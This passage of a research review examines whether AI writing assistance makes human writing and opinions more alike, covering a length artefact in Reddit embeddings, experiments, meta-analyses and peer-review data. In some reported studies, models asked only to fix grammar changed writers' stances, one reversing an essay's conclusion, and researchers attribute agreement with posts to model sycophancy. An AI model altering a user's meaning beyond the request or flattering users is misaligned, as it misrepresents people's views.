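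They then built a placebo by replacing each comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any group and any month, so that each month kept only its distribution of comment lengths. They repeated this 50 times. The placebo series for conservatives had a correlation of 0.97 with the real one. In the comparison of right and left, the difference was 0.0089 in the real data and 0.0072 in the placebo, which is 81% as large. A stricter version, which used a single pool of long comments cut to the lengths seen in each month, reproduced 78% of the real difference.

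To hold length fixed, Liu and Shu sorted the comments into five bands by word count, calculated the mean cosine within each band and averaged the five results. They did this with DeBERTa and with BGE and mpnet, two encoders trained specifically to measure sentence similarity. The last two columns give the difference between right and left in standard deviations of the monthly series.

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random comments | Same comments, from 10 to 150 words | Right–left difference, raw | Right–left difference, length held fixed |
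|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.904 to 0.968 | 3.96 | 1.09 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.452 to 0.612 | 2.63 | 0.44 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | Between 0.125 and 0.151, no steady rise | 0.67 | 0.08 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. With mpnet and all 6.06 million comments, the estimate is 0.00.

The left and right converged from 2019 to 2022 in both forums. Comment length cannot explain this, because the convergence remained when length was held fixed, and a placebo that kept only each camp's comment lengths showed almost no distance between the camps in any year. A program trained to tell the two camps' comments apart also got worse at it. In r/AskConservatives, its score fell from 0.69 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing.

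### Where else the problem may occur

Liu and Shu looked for the same artefact in 575,000 answers from eight sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. On two large technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, the DeBERTa measure rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release, but the length placebo rose by more, 1.9 and 2.1. The DeBERTa result is therefore not strong evidence that AI had made technical answers more uniform. Answers had become slightly longer, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. On Reddit the false signal came from comments getting shorter, so knowing whether texts got longer or shorter is not enough to predict which way a result is biased.

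News can also create a false signal of homogenization. Liu and Shu chose 30 American political events in advance and found that comments in the two political forums became more similar in the week of the event and the week after. The effect was gone by the sixth week. It came from people discussing the same subject, since similarity did not rise once Liu and Shu removed the week's dominant topic. In r/AskALiberal the largest jump was in the week of 7 October 2023, so a simple comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT would count some of the reaction to the Hamas attack on Israel as homogenization.

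Liu and Shu examined 31 studies that measure homogenization or diversity with embeddings, and rated ten at medium or higher risk of the length artefact. The risk is greatest when a study follows texts over time, or when it uses an encoder like DeBERTa, which was never trained to judge similarity, to compare groups whose texts differ in length. The ten at-risk studies include six of the 12 that compare periods and four of the other 19. As far as Liu and Shu could verify, none of the 12 adjusted the similarity measure for length. A high rating means only that the conditions for the artefact are present, so some of these findings may well hold up under a proper check.

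One prominent finding held up when it was tested again. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, short stories by writers who had received AI ideas were more alike than stories by writers who had not. Liu and Shu re-encoded the 293 stories and found the effect with all three encoders, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations on the original measure. Because writers were randomly assigned, news and changes in who is writing can't explain the difference. Length might explain part of it, since the AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer. With length controlled, the DeBERTa estimate was 0.21 and just short of statistical significance.

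### A correction that can reverse a true effect

If all embeddings share a large common part, researchers can remove it by centring, which means subtracting the collection's average vector from each text's vector. They often then renormalise, which means rescaling each result to length 1 so that they can use cosines again. When Liu and Shu did this to Doshi and Hauser's stories, the effect changed sign for every encoder, and the AI-assisted stories appeared more diverse by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

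The trouble comes from the second step. The AI-assisted stories were more typical, so their vectors lay close to the average, and little was left of them after the subtraction. Renormalising blows these small remainders up to full size. Suppose that two stories from each group have the following positions once the average of a large collection has been subtracted:

| | Positions after centring | Distance between them | Cosine after renormalising |
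|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | (−0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.2) | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Unassisted | (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.3) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The AI-assisted stories are closer together than the unassisted ones, but they lie on either side of the average, so after renormalising they point in very different directions. The unassisted stories lie on the same side, so they look alike.

A safer measure is each text's squared distance from the average of its own group, without renormalising, because subtracting the same vector from every text cannot change these distances. On the stories, this measure recovered the original effect, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. Centring does not remove the length problem either. In the Reddit data, similarity after centring and renormalising was high for very short excerpts, close to zero at 40 words and high again at 150.

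### Checks to look for

The most useful check on a claim that texts have converged over time is a length placebo, reported next to the main result. Researchers can run it by reshuffling the embeddings they already have. If the placebo shows a similar rise in similarity, text length probably explains the result. Holding length fixed, as Liu and Shu did with their five length bands, then shows whether any convergence remains.

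A result should also hold across several encoders, including some trained to judge similarity. The Reddit asymmetry would have failed this test at the start, since the raw difference was only 0.67 standard deviations with mpnet. Agreement between statistical designs is less reassuring, since Liu's designs agreed only because they all analysed the same faulty series.

Results also depend on the choice of baseline period. When Liu and Shu estimated the earlier trend from 2021 onwards, leaving out the years in which comments shortened fastest, the original estimate fell from 3.26 standard deviations to 1.03 and was no longer significant. Another check is to rerun the analysis with false dates, a test the August finding had already failed. Simulating data with no effect shows how often a design produces false positives. Even when comment length stayed constant, Liu and Shu's regression found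 a significant break in 10% to 15% of simulations instead of the intended 5%, so a p-value of 0.02 from such a design is weak evidence.

The same caution applies to the corrected results. The retraction and the diagnosis are preprints, and Liu is an author of both. The finding that the camps converged early comes from two political forums, whose users chose to debate the other side and may not resemble other people. Liu and Shu chose their corrected measure after seeing the artefact, and their risk ratings are their own judgement. They have not shown that AI had no effect on these forums. With the later baseline, the corrected difference between right and left is 1.31 standard deviations (p = 0.16), which is compatible with no asymmetry and with a fairly large one.

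## Whether AI-assisted writing becomes more alike

Experiments with random assignment avoid most of the problems that undermined the Reddit finding, but they are less realistic. A few hundred people paid to write for ten minutes may not use AI as they would for a job application or a novel.

### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known experiment of this kind is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and the others received up to five three-sentence story ideas from a language model. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that AI help made the stories more novel, especially for writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test. But the AI-assisted stories also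 had more similar plots. Each writer benefits from taking the ideas while the collection loses variety, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls a social dilemma.

Other early experiments had similar results. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, found less variety across writers who had a model's help. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT with a different creativity tool, so all 36 participants had some help. Participants using ChatGPT produced more ideas and more detailed ones, but felt less responsible for them, and different people's ideas were harder to tell apart.

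In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave AI suggestions to Indian and American writers. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike by moving the Indian writers towards Western styles, a shift that a study of only American writers would miss.

The gaps in variety are far larger when AI works alone. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's. In a toy-design task described in *AI and jobs*, only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of people's, though these figures depend on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) criticises earlier research for mostly comparing text by AI alone with text by people alone.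 People who write with AI change or ignore some of its suggestions, which should preserve more variety than these numbers imply.

### The average effect across 19 studies

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, meaning that AI-assisted work was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random score from the AI-assisted group would be higher than a random score from the unassisted group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The difference is small but statistically significant, and publication bias does not explain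 it.

The effect varies by task. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments into four kinds: open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip, idea generation for a defined problem such as improving public transport, writing, and visual art. They found the strongest effect for defined problems and no strong evidence of differences among the other three. This may be because people who need a workable answer to a specific question rely more on the model's first suggestions, which tend to be the obvious ones.

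De Rooij and Biskjaer are partly right to argue that a small effect can matter because so many people use similar systems. As more people use AI, a larger share of all writing is affected, but the similarity between any two users' texts does not rise just because a third person starts using it. For the effect to exceed a third of a standard deviation, it would have to build up over time, for instance because people learn from one another's AI-assisted work, and one-off experiments cannot detect such a buildup.

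### Reddit stories, local news and scientific abstracts

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), Sourati and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They collected 318,490 short stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit fiction forum; 379,583 articles from Patch, an American local news network; and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints on language and vision from arXiv. All three datasets begin in January 2018. The Patch articles end in November 2023, and the stories and abstracts end in November 2024.

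The researchers scored each text on five features: the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same, the unpredictability of the vocabulary, the distance between grammatically linked words, the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words), and the number of words that occur only once. For each month, they calculated each feature's variance across texts and averaged the five variances.

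They then ran an interrupted time series analysis around ChatGPT's release. They also used a Granger test to check whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months, estimated by the detector Binoculars, improved a forecast of the variance. This test can show that one series helps predict another, but not that it causes the other.

| Texts | Trend before release | Sudden change at release | Change in slope afterwards | Does AI use predict variance? |
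|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | None detected (p = 0.70) | Downward (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected (p = 0.10) | Downward (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Large drop (p < 0.001) | Downward (p = 0.049) | No (p = 0.11) |

After ChatGPT's release, variance fell on arXiv, Patch and Reddit relative to its earlier trend. On arXiv it had already been falling for years, and the decline became nearly three times as steep. Sourati and colleagues also describe a sharp drop at the launch itself, but only Patch had one, and on Reddit variance was estimated to have jumped at that point.

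The Patch result is hard to attribute to AI. The drop came at once, before many local reporters could have started using ChatGPT, and AI use did not predict the variance. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards shield news from AI's influence, but this would not explain why news was the only source to drop suddenly. A change in Patch's contributors or formats in late 2022 would explain the drop just as well.

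The Reddit prediction is less solid than its p-value suggests, because the test used the previous 20 months of both series and had to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. The test also used all 20 months together, so it cannot show that the effect took 20 months to arrive, although Sourati and colleagues take the long lag as a sign that Reddit users adopted AI gradually.

Most of the five features also depend on text length, so the variance could fall with no change in style if stories became more uniform in length. The study gives fair evidence that style became more uniform in these three places after 2022, and weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

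### What rewriting does to variety

In the second part of the study, Sourati and colleagues tested AI's effect directly by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. They asked each model to rephrase the text and, separately, to improve its grammar and syntax. The writers and topics stayed the same, so the models must have caused any change in variance.

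Ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source produced a statistically significant fall in variance. The reported range is 21% to 50%, but the study's table lists one significant fall of 18%. The 50% fall came from Llama 3 rephrasing Reddit stories, and the other nine were between 18% and 31%. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of arXiv abstracts, the variance rose by 23%.

Sourati and colleagues' supplementary results on other kinds of text do not fully support their conclusion that the instruction given to the model makes little difference. GPT-3.5 reduced the variance of speeches in the US Congress under all 12 instructions tested, in one case by 64%. But on Facebook posts, asking it for plain language, natural wording or better readability raised the variance by 12% to 15%, perhaps because it edited some posts heavily and barely changed others.

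These figures describe a world in which a model rewrites everything. When only some people use AI, the variance of the whole group depends on three things: the variance among human texts, the variance among AI-modified texts, and the distance between the two averages. If a share α of the texts is AI-modified,

total variance = (1 − α)V₁ + αV₂ + α(1 − α)D²

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the human and AI-modified texts, and D is the distance between their averages. Suppose that V₁ is 1, that rewriting lowers variance by a quarter, so V₂ is 0.75, and that D is 0.5. If 20% of the texts are AI-modified, the total is 0.8 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.99, almost the same as before. At 80% it is 0.84. If D were 1, the total at 20% would be 1.11, so the first users of AI would make the group more varied, because they would add a new style to the existing ones. A steady measure during the early years of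 AI use is therefore poor evidence that convergence will not come later.

### The case for broad homogenization

In a 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati and colleagues argue that such results are parts of one process that affects language, perspectives and reasoning. Users tend to accept a model's suggestion if it is good enough, instead of working out their own. They then publish text that resembles the model's. This text becomes training data for the next models, which narrows the range again.

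The article also explains why AI might differ from earlier technologies that people blamed for making culture uniform. Schools, books and search engines spread the same knowledge widely, but each person still had to digest it and put it into words, which produced variety. A language model can supply the finished argument, and a few models do so for hundreds of millions of people. Losing that variety could do practical as well as cultural harm. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which groups of people who approached problems differently did better than groups of the most able individuals.

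They acknowledge that some standardization helps people understand one another, and that nobody has yet followed users long enough to measure lasting effects on how they think. So most of their evidence concerns separate steps, such as what models write or how people respond in one session. The claim that these steps form a self-reinforcing loop is a reasonable but untested hypothesis.

A mathematical model casts some doubt on the last step, retraining. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, represent each author's style as a set of frequencies. An author who prefers to use a form with frequency r, and whose AI model uses it with frequency q, gradually settles at

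(1 − λ)r + λq

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to conform. Suppose one author would choose "utilize" over "use" 20% of the time, another 60% and the model 90%. If λ is 0.5, the authors end up at 55% and 75%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. If λ is 1, both end up at 90% and the gap disappears.

Now suppose the developer keeps retraining the model on what these two authors write. They settle at 30% and 50% instead, and the gap is still 20 points. In this mathematical model, retraining changes which style people converge on without making them any more alike. This result holds only if authors feel equal pressure to conform and their own preferences stay fixed. If their preferences drift towards the language model, as the spread of "delve" in speech suggests they might, the gap can keep shrinking. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their equations only in simulations,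 so how strongly real writers conform is still unknown.

They also show why people might conform too much. A writer who adopts the standard style benefits from clear, fluent prose, while other people bear most of the loss of variety. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study faced the same incentive.

### Which part of the writing a person does

If convergence depends on how people use AI, a different way of working might prevent it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories that went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories, a different person did each stage, and for others GPT-4 Turbo did them all. For the rest, people did one kind of task and the AI did everything else. The researchers measured diversity as one minus a story's average similarity to other stories on the same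 prompt. This measure was unrelated to story length, so differences in length are unlikely to explain differences in diversity.

Stories written only by AI scored 0.19 for diversity and those written only by people 0.53. Readers nevertheless rated the AI stories as more creative, at 5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale. The final diversity of the mixed chains depended on what people had done:

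| Task done by people | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Reviewers added almost no variety, because the AI often ignored their advice. People who wrote the draft had to follow an AI plan, and later AI revisions removed some of the variety they had introduced. Variety from a human plan survived better. Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best role for people because it kept creativity close to the AI level, whereas human revision seemed to lower it. However, the differences in creativity among the mixed chains were not statistically significant. People also revised each story twice but planned it only once, which gives revision an advantage in the diversity comparison.

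Even the best mixed arrangement produced much less diverse stories than the all-human chains. Diversity also fell in the all-human chains, by 0.11 between the draft and the second revision. Editing by several people can evidently bring stories closer to the prompt and to one another, so some of the convergence in professional writing may come from editing itself.

### Several assistants instead of one

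Another remedy is to consult more than one model. In Knowledge at Wharton, researchers on AI brainstorming recommend trying several models, starting from people's own ideas, and breaking a request into smaller steps. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested the first suggestion in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. They gave people five minutes to write an argumentative essay and five to write a creative one. Some worked alone, some had one assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and some had both in different roles. For the argumentative essay, one assistant raised objections while the other checked logic and evidence. After exclusions, 247 people remained.

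A language model then extracted three to five main points from every essay, and the researchers calculated how similar these points were across writers. The average cosine similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Essay quality improved by about the same amount with one assistant as with two.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that two assistants preserved more variety than one. The results point in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The difference between one assistant and none was significant at p = 0.033, but would not be after a standard correction for making three comparisons. Even if two assistants do help, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a second model from that of the special roles, so one model playing both roles might do as well. People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused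 more often.

Adding more models may also not add much variety. Dolan describes an experiment in which Wenger and Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Although the chatbots came from different companies, their answers were much more alike than the people's. Raising the randomness of the output made the answers more varied but also produced nonsense. Giving assistants different roles may therefore work better than using more of them.

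### One task or a whole society

Nearly all these experiments measure convergence within a single task, by comparing people's responses to the same prompt. A society's writing spans many tasks, from love letters to tax appeals, and much of its variety comes from differences between them. Total variance is the average variance within tasks plus the variance between the tasks' averages. Suppose 80% of the variance in some feature lies between tasks. If AI reduces the variance within each task by a quarter and leaves the differences between tasks unchanged, total variance falls by only 5%.

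AI may also affect variety across genres. Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models write in a similar dense style whatever the genre, which would make different kinds of writing more alike as well. But AI could also help people attempt kinds of writing they would otherwise have avoided. An experiment with one prompt cannot detect either change.

Whether AI-assisted writing appears more alike also depends on which feature is measured. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose that AI makes wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike. If so, a study of style alone could find growing diversity while a society's ideas were converging.

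Evidence from real populations still covers one activity at a time. The Reddit, Patch and arXiv series each follow a single genre. *AI and jobs* describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which feedback from AI analysis tools improved individual play, but players across the platform converged on similar openings. This convergence was large in scale, but chess has a clear measure of success, and the tools were a different kind of AI from those used for writing. Of the studies here, only Agarwal and colleagues' compares writers from different societies, and its participants were also assigned their writing tasks.

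Convergence across a society would be more likely if the effect carried over from one task to the next. In a few of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled, participants did a new creative task after they had stopped using AI, and their work was still somewhat more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary.

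## Opinions expressed in AI-assisted writing

Viewpoint diversity is the range of stances and arguments in a collection of texts, together with how evenly the texts divide among them. Suppose a ministry receives 100 letters about a planned bypass, of which 40 support the road, 40 oppose it and 20 take no side. Of the next 100 letters, 20 support it, 20 oppose it and 60 take no side. Counting the stances gives three both times, but viewpoint diversity has fallen because most of the letters now take no side.

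The effective number of stances takes this into account. It applies the formula of the Vendi score to pᵢ, the share of texts with stance i:

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Three equally common stances would give 3. For the letters, the number falls from 2.87 to 2.59.

The formula also applies to arguments. Forty opponents of the bypass might raise various objections, such as the noise, the cost and the loss of farmland, or they might all object to the noise. Viewpoint diversity is lower in the second case, even if their wording is just as varied.

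Embeddings are a poor substitute for reading the letters, because letters for and against the bypass share a subject and may have very similar embeddings. Changes in text length can also distort comparisons over time. Liu and Shu name Corpus and colleagues' 2025 study of petitions among those that could be affected.

### More neutral essays

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 American native speakers of English write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with a chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, which participants could use however they liked. The researchers counted the 28 people who estimated that the chatbot wrote less than 40% of their text as light users or non-users, and the other 27 as heavy users. They checked these estimates against the chat transcripts. Another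 model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written alone had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

The chatbot may not have caused this difference, because people decided for themselves how heavily to use it. Suppose half of all people are undecided about money and happiness and write a neutral essay 50% of the time, while the other half have a firm view and write one 10% of the time. Among people who write alone, 30% of essays will be neutral. If only the undecided people in the chatbot group use the chatbot heavily, and it changes nobody's stance, 50% of the heavy users' essays will still be neutral. That share is 67% higher than among people who write alone.

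In this example, 30% of the essays in the chatbot group as a whole would also be neutral. The reliable comparison is therefore between all 55 people with a chatbot and all 45 without one, because people were assigned to those groups at random. But the experiment is too small to draw firm conclusions from that comparison. If the chatbot raised the neutral share among heavy users by 20 percentage points and had no effect on the others, the two groups would differ by about 10 points, with a standard error of about 9.

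An effect on the opinions people express is still plausible. One participant asked the chatbot how money leads to happiness, and the answer began with a caveat that the relationship is complex and that money does not guarantee happiness. The participant used only the supporting arguments and wrote an essay in favour. Pasting in the whole answer would have produced a neutral essay.

It is also unclear whether the neutral essays misrepresented their writers' views. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays fail to convey people's actual opinions, but the questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to AI and writing, not participants' views on money. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, an earlier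 version of the study with 50 users, also reported this loss of creativity and voice.

### Which arguments writers use

Two people can keep their own stances and still end up making the same argument if both take it from an assistant. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an editor that suggested how to continue whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers instructed the assistant, which was based on the older model GPT-3, to argue for one side. Right after each session, they replayed it and asked the writer what they had been thinking at particular moments.

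The suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out their next point. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Judging a finished sentence took less effort than composing one, and many writers accepted any suggestion they broadly agreed with, or that at least did not contradict their views. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another already thought social media harmful but said afterwards that they would probably have given a different reason without the assistant, a change that would not show up in a count of stances.

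The writers felt in control throughout because they could always delete or change a suggestion, but rejecting a suggestion does not bring back the idea it interrupted.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar assistant, and sorted the content into 20 topics, such as mental health. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they tended to write about it, even excluding text they had accepted directly. Some of this correlation must arise because the assistant continues what a person has already typed, so someone writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The interviews are better evidence that suggestions can replace a writer's own ideas. They don't show how often this happens with ordinary assistants, because this one was deliberately biased and constantly interrupted people. Someone who finishes a draft before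 asking for help would be less exposed to this effect.

In the essays on money and happiness, people who wrote without AI drew more on their own experience, while heavy chatbot users relied more on statistics and expert opinion and used about half as many pronouns. This change probably narrows the range of arguments, since experiences differ from person to person and well-known statistics do not, but Abdulhai and colleagues classified types of argument and did not count distinct arguments. They also cite a hypothesis by Qiu and colleagues (2025) that the models' output could reinforce the models' existing leanings over time.

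Peer reviews provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. A detector had classified 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers submitted to the conference, each with one review that the detector classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated. GPT-4o extracted up to three strengths and three weaknesses of the paper from each review. The table shows the approximate share of reviews that mention each point, calculated from their figures.

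| Point mentioned | Human reviews | AI-generated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Generalization, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

AI-generated reviews focused less on whether a paper is readable and more on whether its method would work elsewhere or at a larger scale. Some of the differences are small in absolute terms. AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to praise reproducibility, but very few reviews of either kind did so.

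The AI-generated reviews also gave higher scores. The paper's abstract reports a difference of one point, but the averages in its results are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who have AI write their reviews may be in more of a hurry or know less about the subject, so they might have been more lenient and less attentive to the writing even without AI. Some may also have chosen the score themselves and used AI only for the text. The comparison therefore shows that authors and editors get different criticism from AI-generated reviews than from human-written ones, but it doesn't show what the same reviewers would have written on their own.

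### Whether editing preserves meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether AI changes the opinions expressed in a person's writing when it is asked only to edit the text. They used 86 student essays from 2021 that argued for or against self-driving cars. Each student had revised a draft using comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own by plotting the embeddings of all the texts.

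The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in many different directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and in roughly the same direction, into a region of the plot that contained no human essays. One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, but Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

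The size of the change depended heavily on the instruction. When the models were asked only to correct grammar and did not see the expert's comments, the average shift was tiny, between 0.010 and 0.013. When they also saw the comments, it was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. The comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to correct only grammar, and the models may have acted on both.

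Abdulhai and colleagues also report large shifts from "minimal" edits, but the prompt for these edits told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which asks for a new text. When measured with a different encoder, this instruction moved essays five to nine times as far as the grammar instruction did. The reported shifts are therefore evidence about rewriting, and only weak evidence about light editing.

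Sourati and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about texts they had asked models to polish, because 87% of their comparisons with the originals gave a cosine similarity above 0.95. But they checked each text separately, while Abdulhai and colleagues also checked whether all the texts shifted in the same direction.

Both results can be true at once. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2(1 − cosine), so a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of √0.1, or about 0.32. If 100 rewritten texts each move by 0.32 in unrelated directions, the changes largely cancel out and the average embedding moves by only about 0.03. If they all move in the same direction, the average moves by the full 0.32. The cosine between each original and its rewrite is 0.95 in both cases, so a high cosine doesn't rule out a shared shift.

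Neither measure directly tests whether the writer's opinion has changed. If a revision swaps "drawbacks" and "benefits" in an essay's conclusion, the essay keeps its subject and nearly all its words, so its cosine similarity with the original would probably stay high. The revisions could also move in the same direction on the plot because they share a style. In the general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used more adjectives, and such changes can move every embedding the same way without changing anyone's opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the revisions moved towards support for self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples and do not report how many essays changed sides.

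In the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues, human readers rated writers on 20 scales from 0 to 100, covering their opinions, personality, emotions and writing quality. When the model had received only the writer's numerical rating of a proposition, ratings of the AI-assisted and unassisted paragraphs differed by 10.5 points on average. The difference was roughly half as large when the model had the writer's complete paragraph, at 6.0 points when told to "improve" it and 4.8 when told to "rewrite" it.

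This evidence suggests that AI editing usually preserves a text's subject but often changes its emphasis and tone. Correcting only grammar changes little on average, but it can occasionally reverse a sentence's meaning, which writers will notice only if they reread the result.

### Stronger opinions in readers' eyes

AI assistance made writers appear more extreme in the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues, which seems to contradict the American finding of more neutral essays. But the models in the British experiment always received some statement of the writer's position and had to produce an opinion paragraph, while the chatbot in the American experiment started with an open question. A model may argue firmly for a position it is given but discuss both sides when it is given only a question. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same model the writer's stance in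 some cases and withholding it in others.

Both effects can reduce viewpoint diversity. If the 20 undecided writers in the first batch of letters about the bypass split evenly between supporting and opposing it, the effective number of stances would fall from 2.87 to 2, even though the writers would disagree more.

AI assistance also made the writers seem more alike, with readers' ratings varying less on 22 of the 29 characteristics they judged. The writers came across as friendlier, more hopeful, better educated and richer, and less angry or disgusted. People sometimes write political letters to express anger, so an official who read the AI-assisted versions could underestimate how strongly they felt while also seeing their positions as more extreme.

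The writers could have prevented much of this by editing. Röttger and colleagues told them to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. Yet when asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political stance seem more extreme, the writers gave an average rating of 35 out of 100.

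In a second experiment, writers who had to acknowledge a warning about distortions, such as seeming more extreme, edited and chose the AI text about as often as writers who saw no warning. In a third experiment, instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 6.2, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

A more elaborate method worked better, reducing the exaggeration to 3.4 points. The researchers trained two models on readers' ratings to predict how extreme a paragraph would seem, had the assistant write several versions, and picked the one closest to the writer's own position. But writers preferred the AI text less often, in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%. Readers tend to see confident, clear writing as more extreme, so the paragraphs that seemed less extreme also seemed less confident and clear, which writers did not want.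 A company that wants people to like its assistant has little reason to use this method.

The participants were paid volunteers writing about propositions the researchers had chosen, and someone writing to their own member of parliament might edit more carefully. But the results do not support the common assumption that a text represents its author's views if the author has read and approved it.

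### Agreement in a thread, division across a forum

If AI assistance makes individual opinions look stronger, political forums might become more divided. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for this effect in 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) based on its phrases. Phrases that Democrats in Congress used more often in 2021, such as "gun violence", lower the score, and those that Republicans used more often, such as "illegal immigrants", raise it.

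The researchers labelled authors as liberal, neutral or conservative by their average score from June to November 2021. They then measured how each group's scores changed between the three months before ChatGPT's release and the three months after it, and subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier. By this measure, liberal authors' scores moved 0.0030 towards the liberal end of the scale, and conservative authors' scores moved 0.0026 towards the conservative end. Both groups' comments also became slightly less hostile.

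Wang and colleagues found that comments that looked AI-assisted leaned further towards the stance of the post they answered than other comments did, and they use this to explain the growing division. They attribute the lean to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user gives them.

More agreement could produce more division. Suppose a forum has two threads, one under a liberal post and one under a conservative post, each with four replies. Most replies come from the poster's own side, and negative numbers represent liberal opinions.

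| | Replies to the liberal post | Replies to the conservative post | Variance within each thread | Variance across the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No echoing | −3, −1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Replies move halfway to posts at −4 and 4 | −3.5, −2.5, −2.5, −1.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 0.5 | 6.75 |
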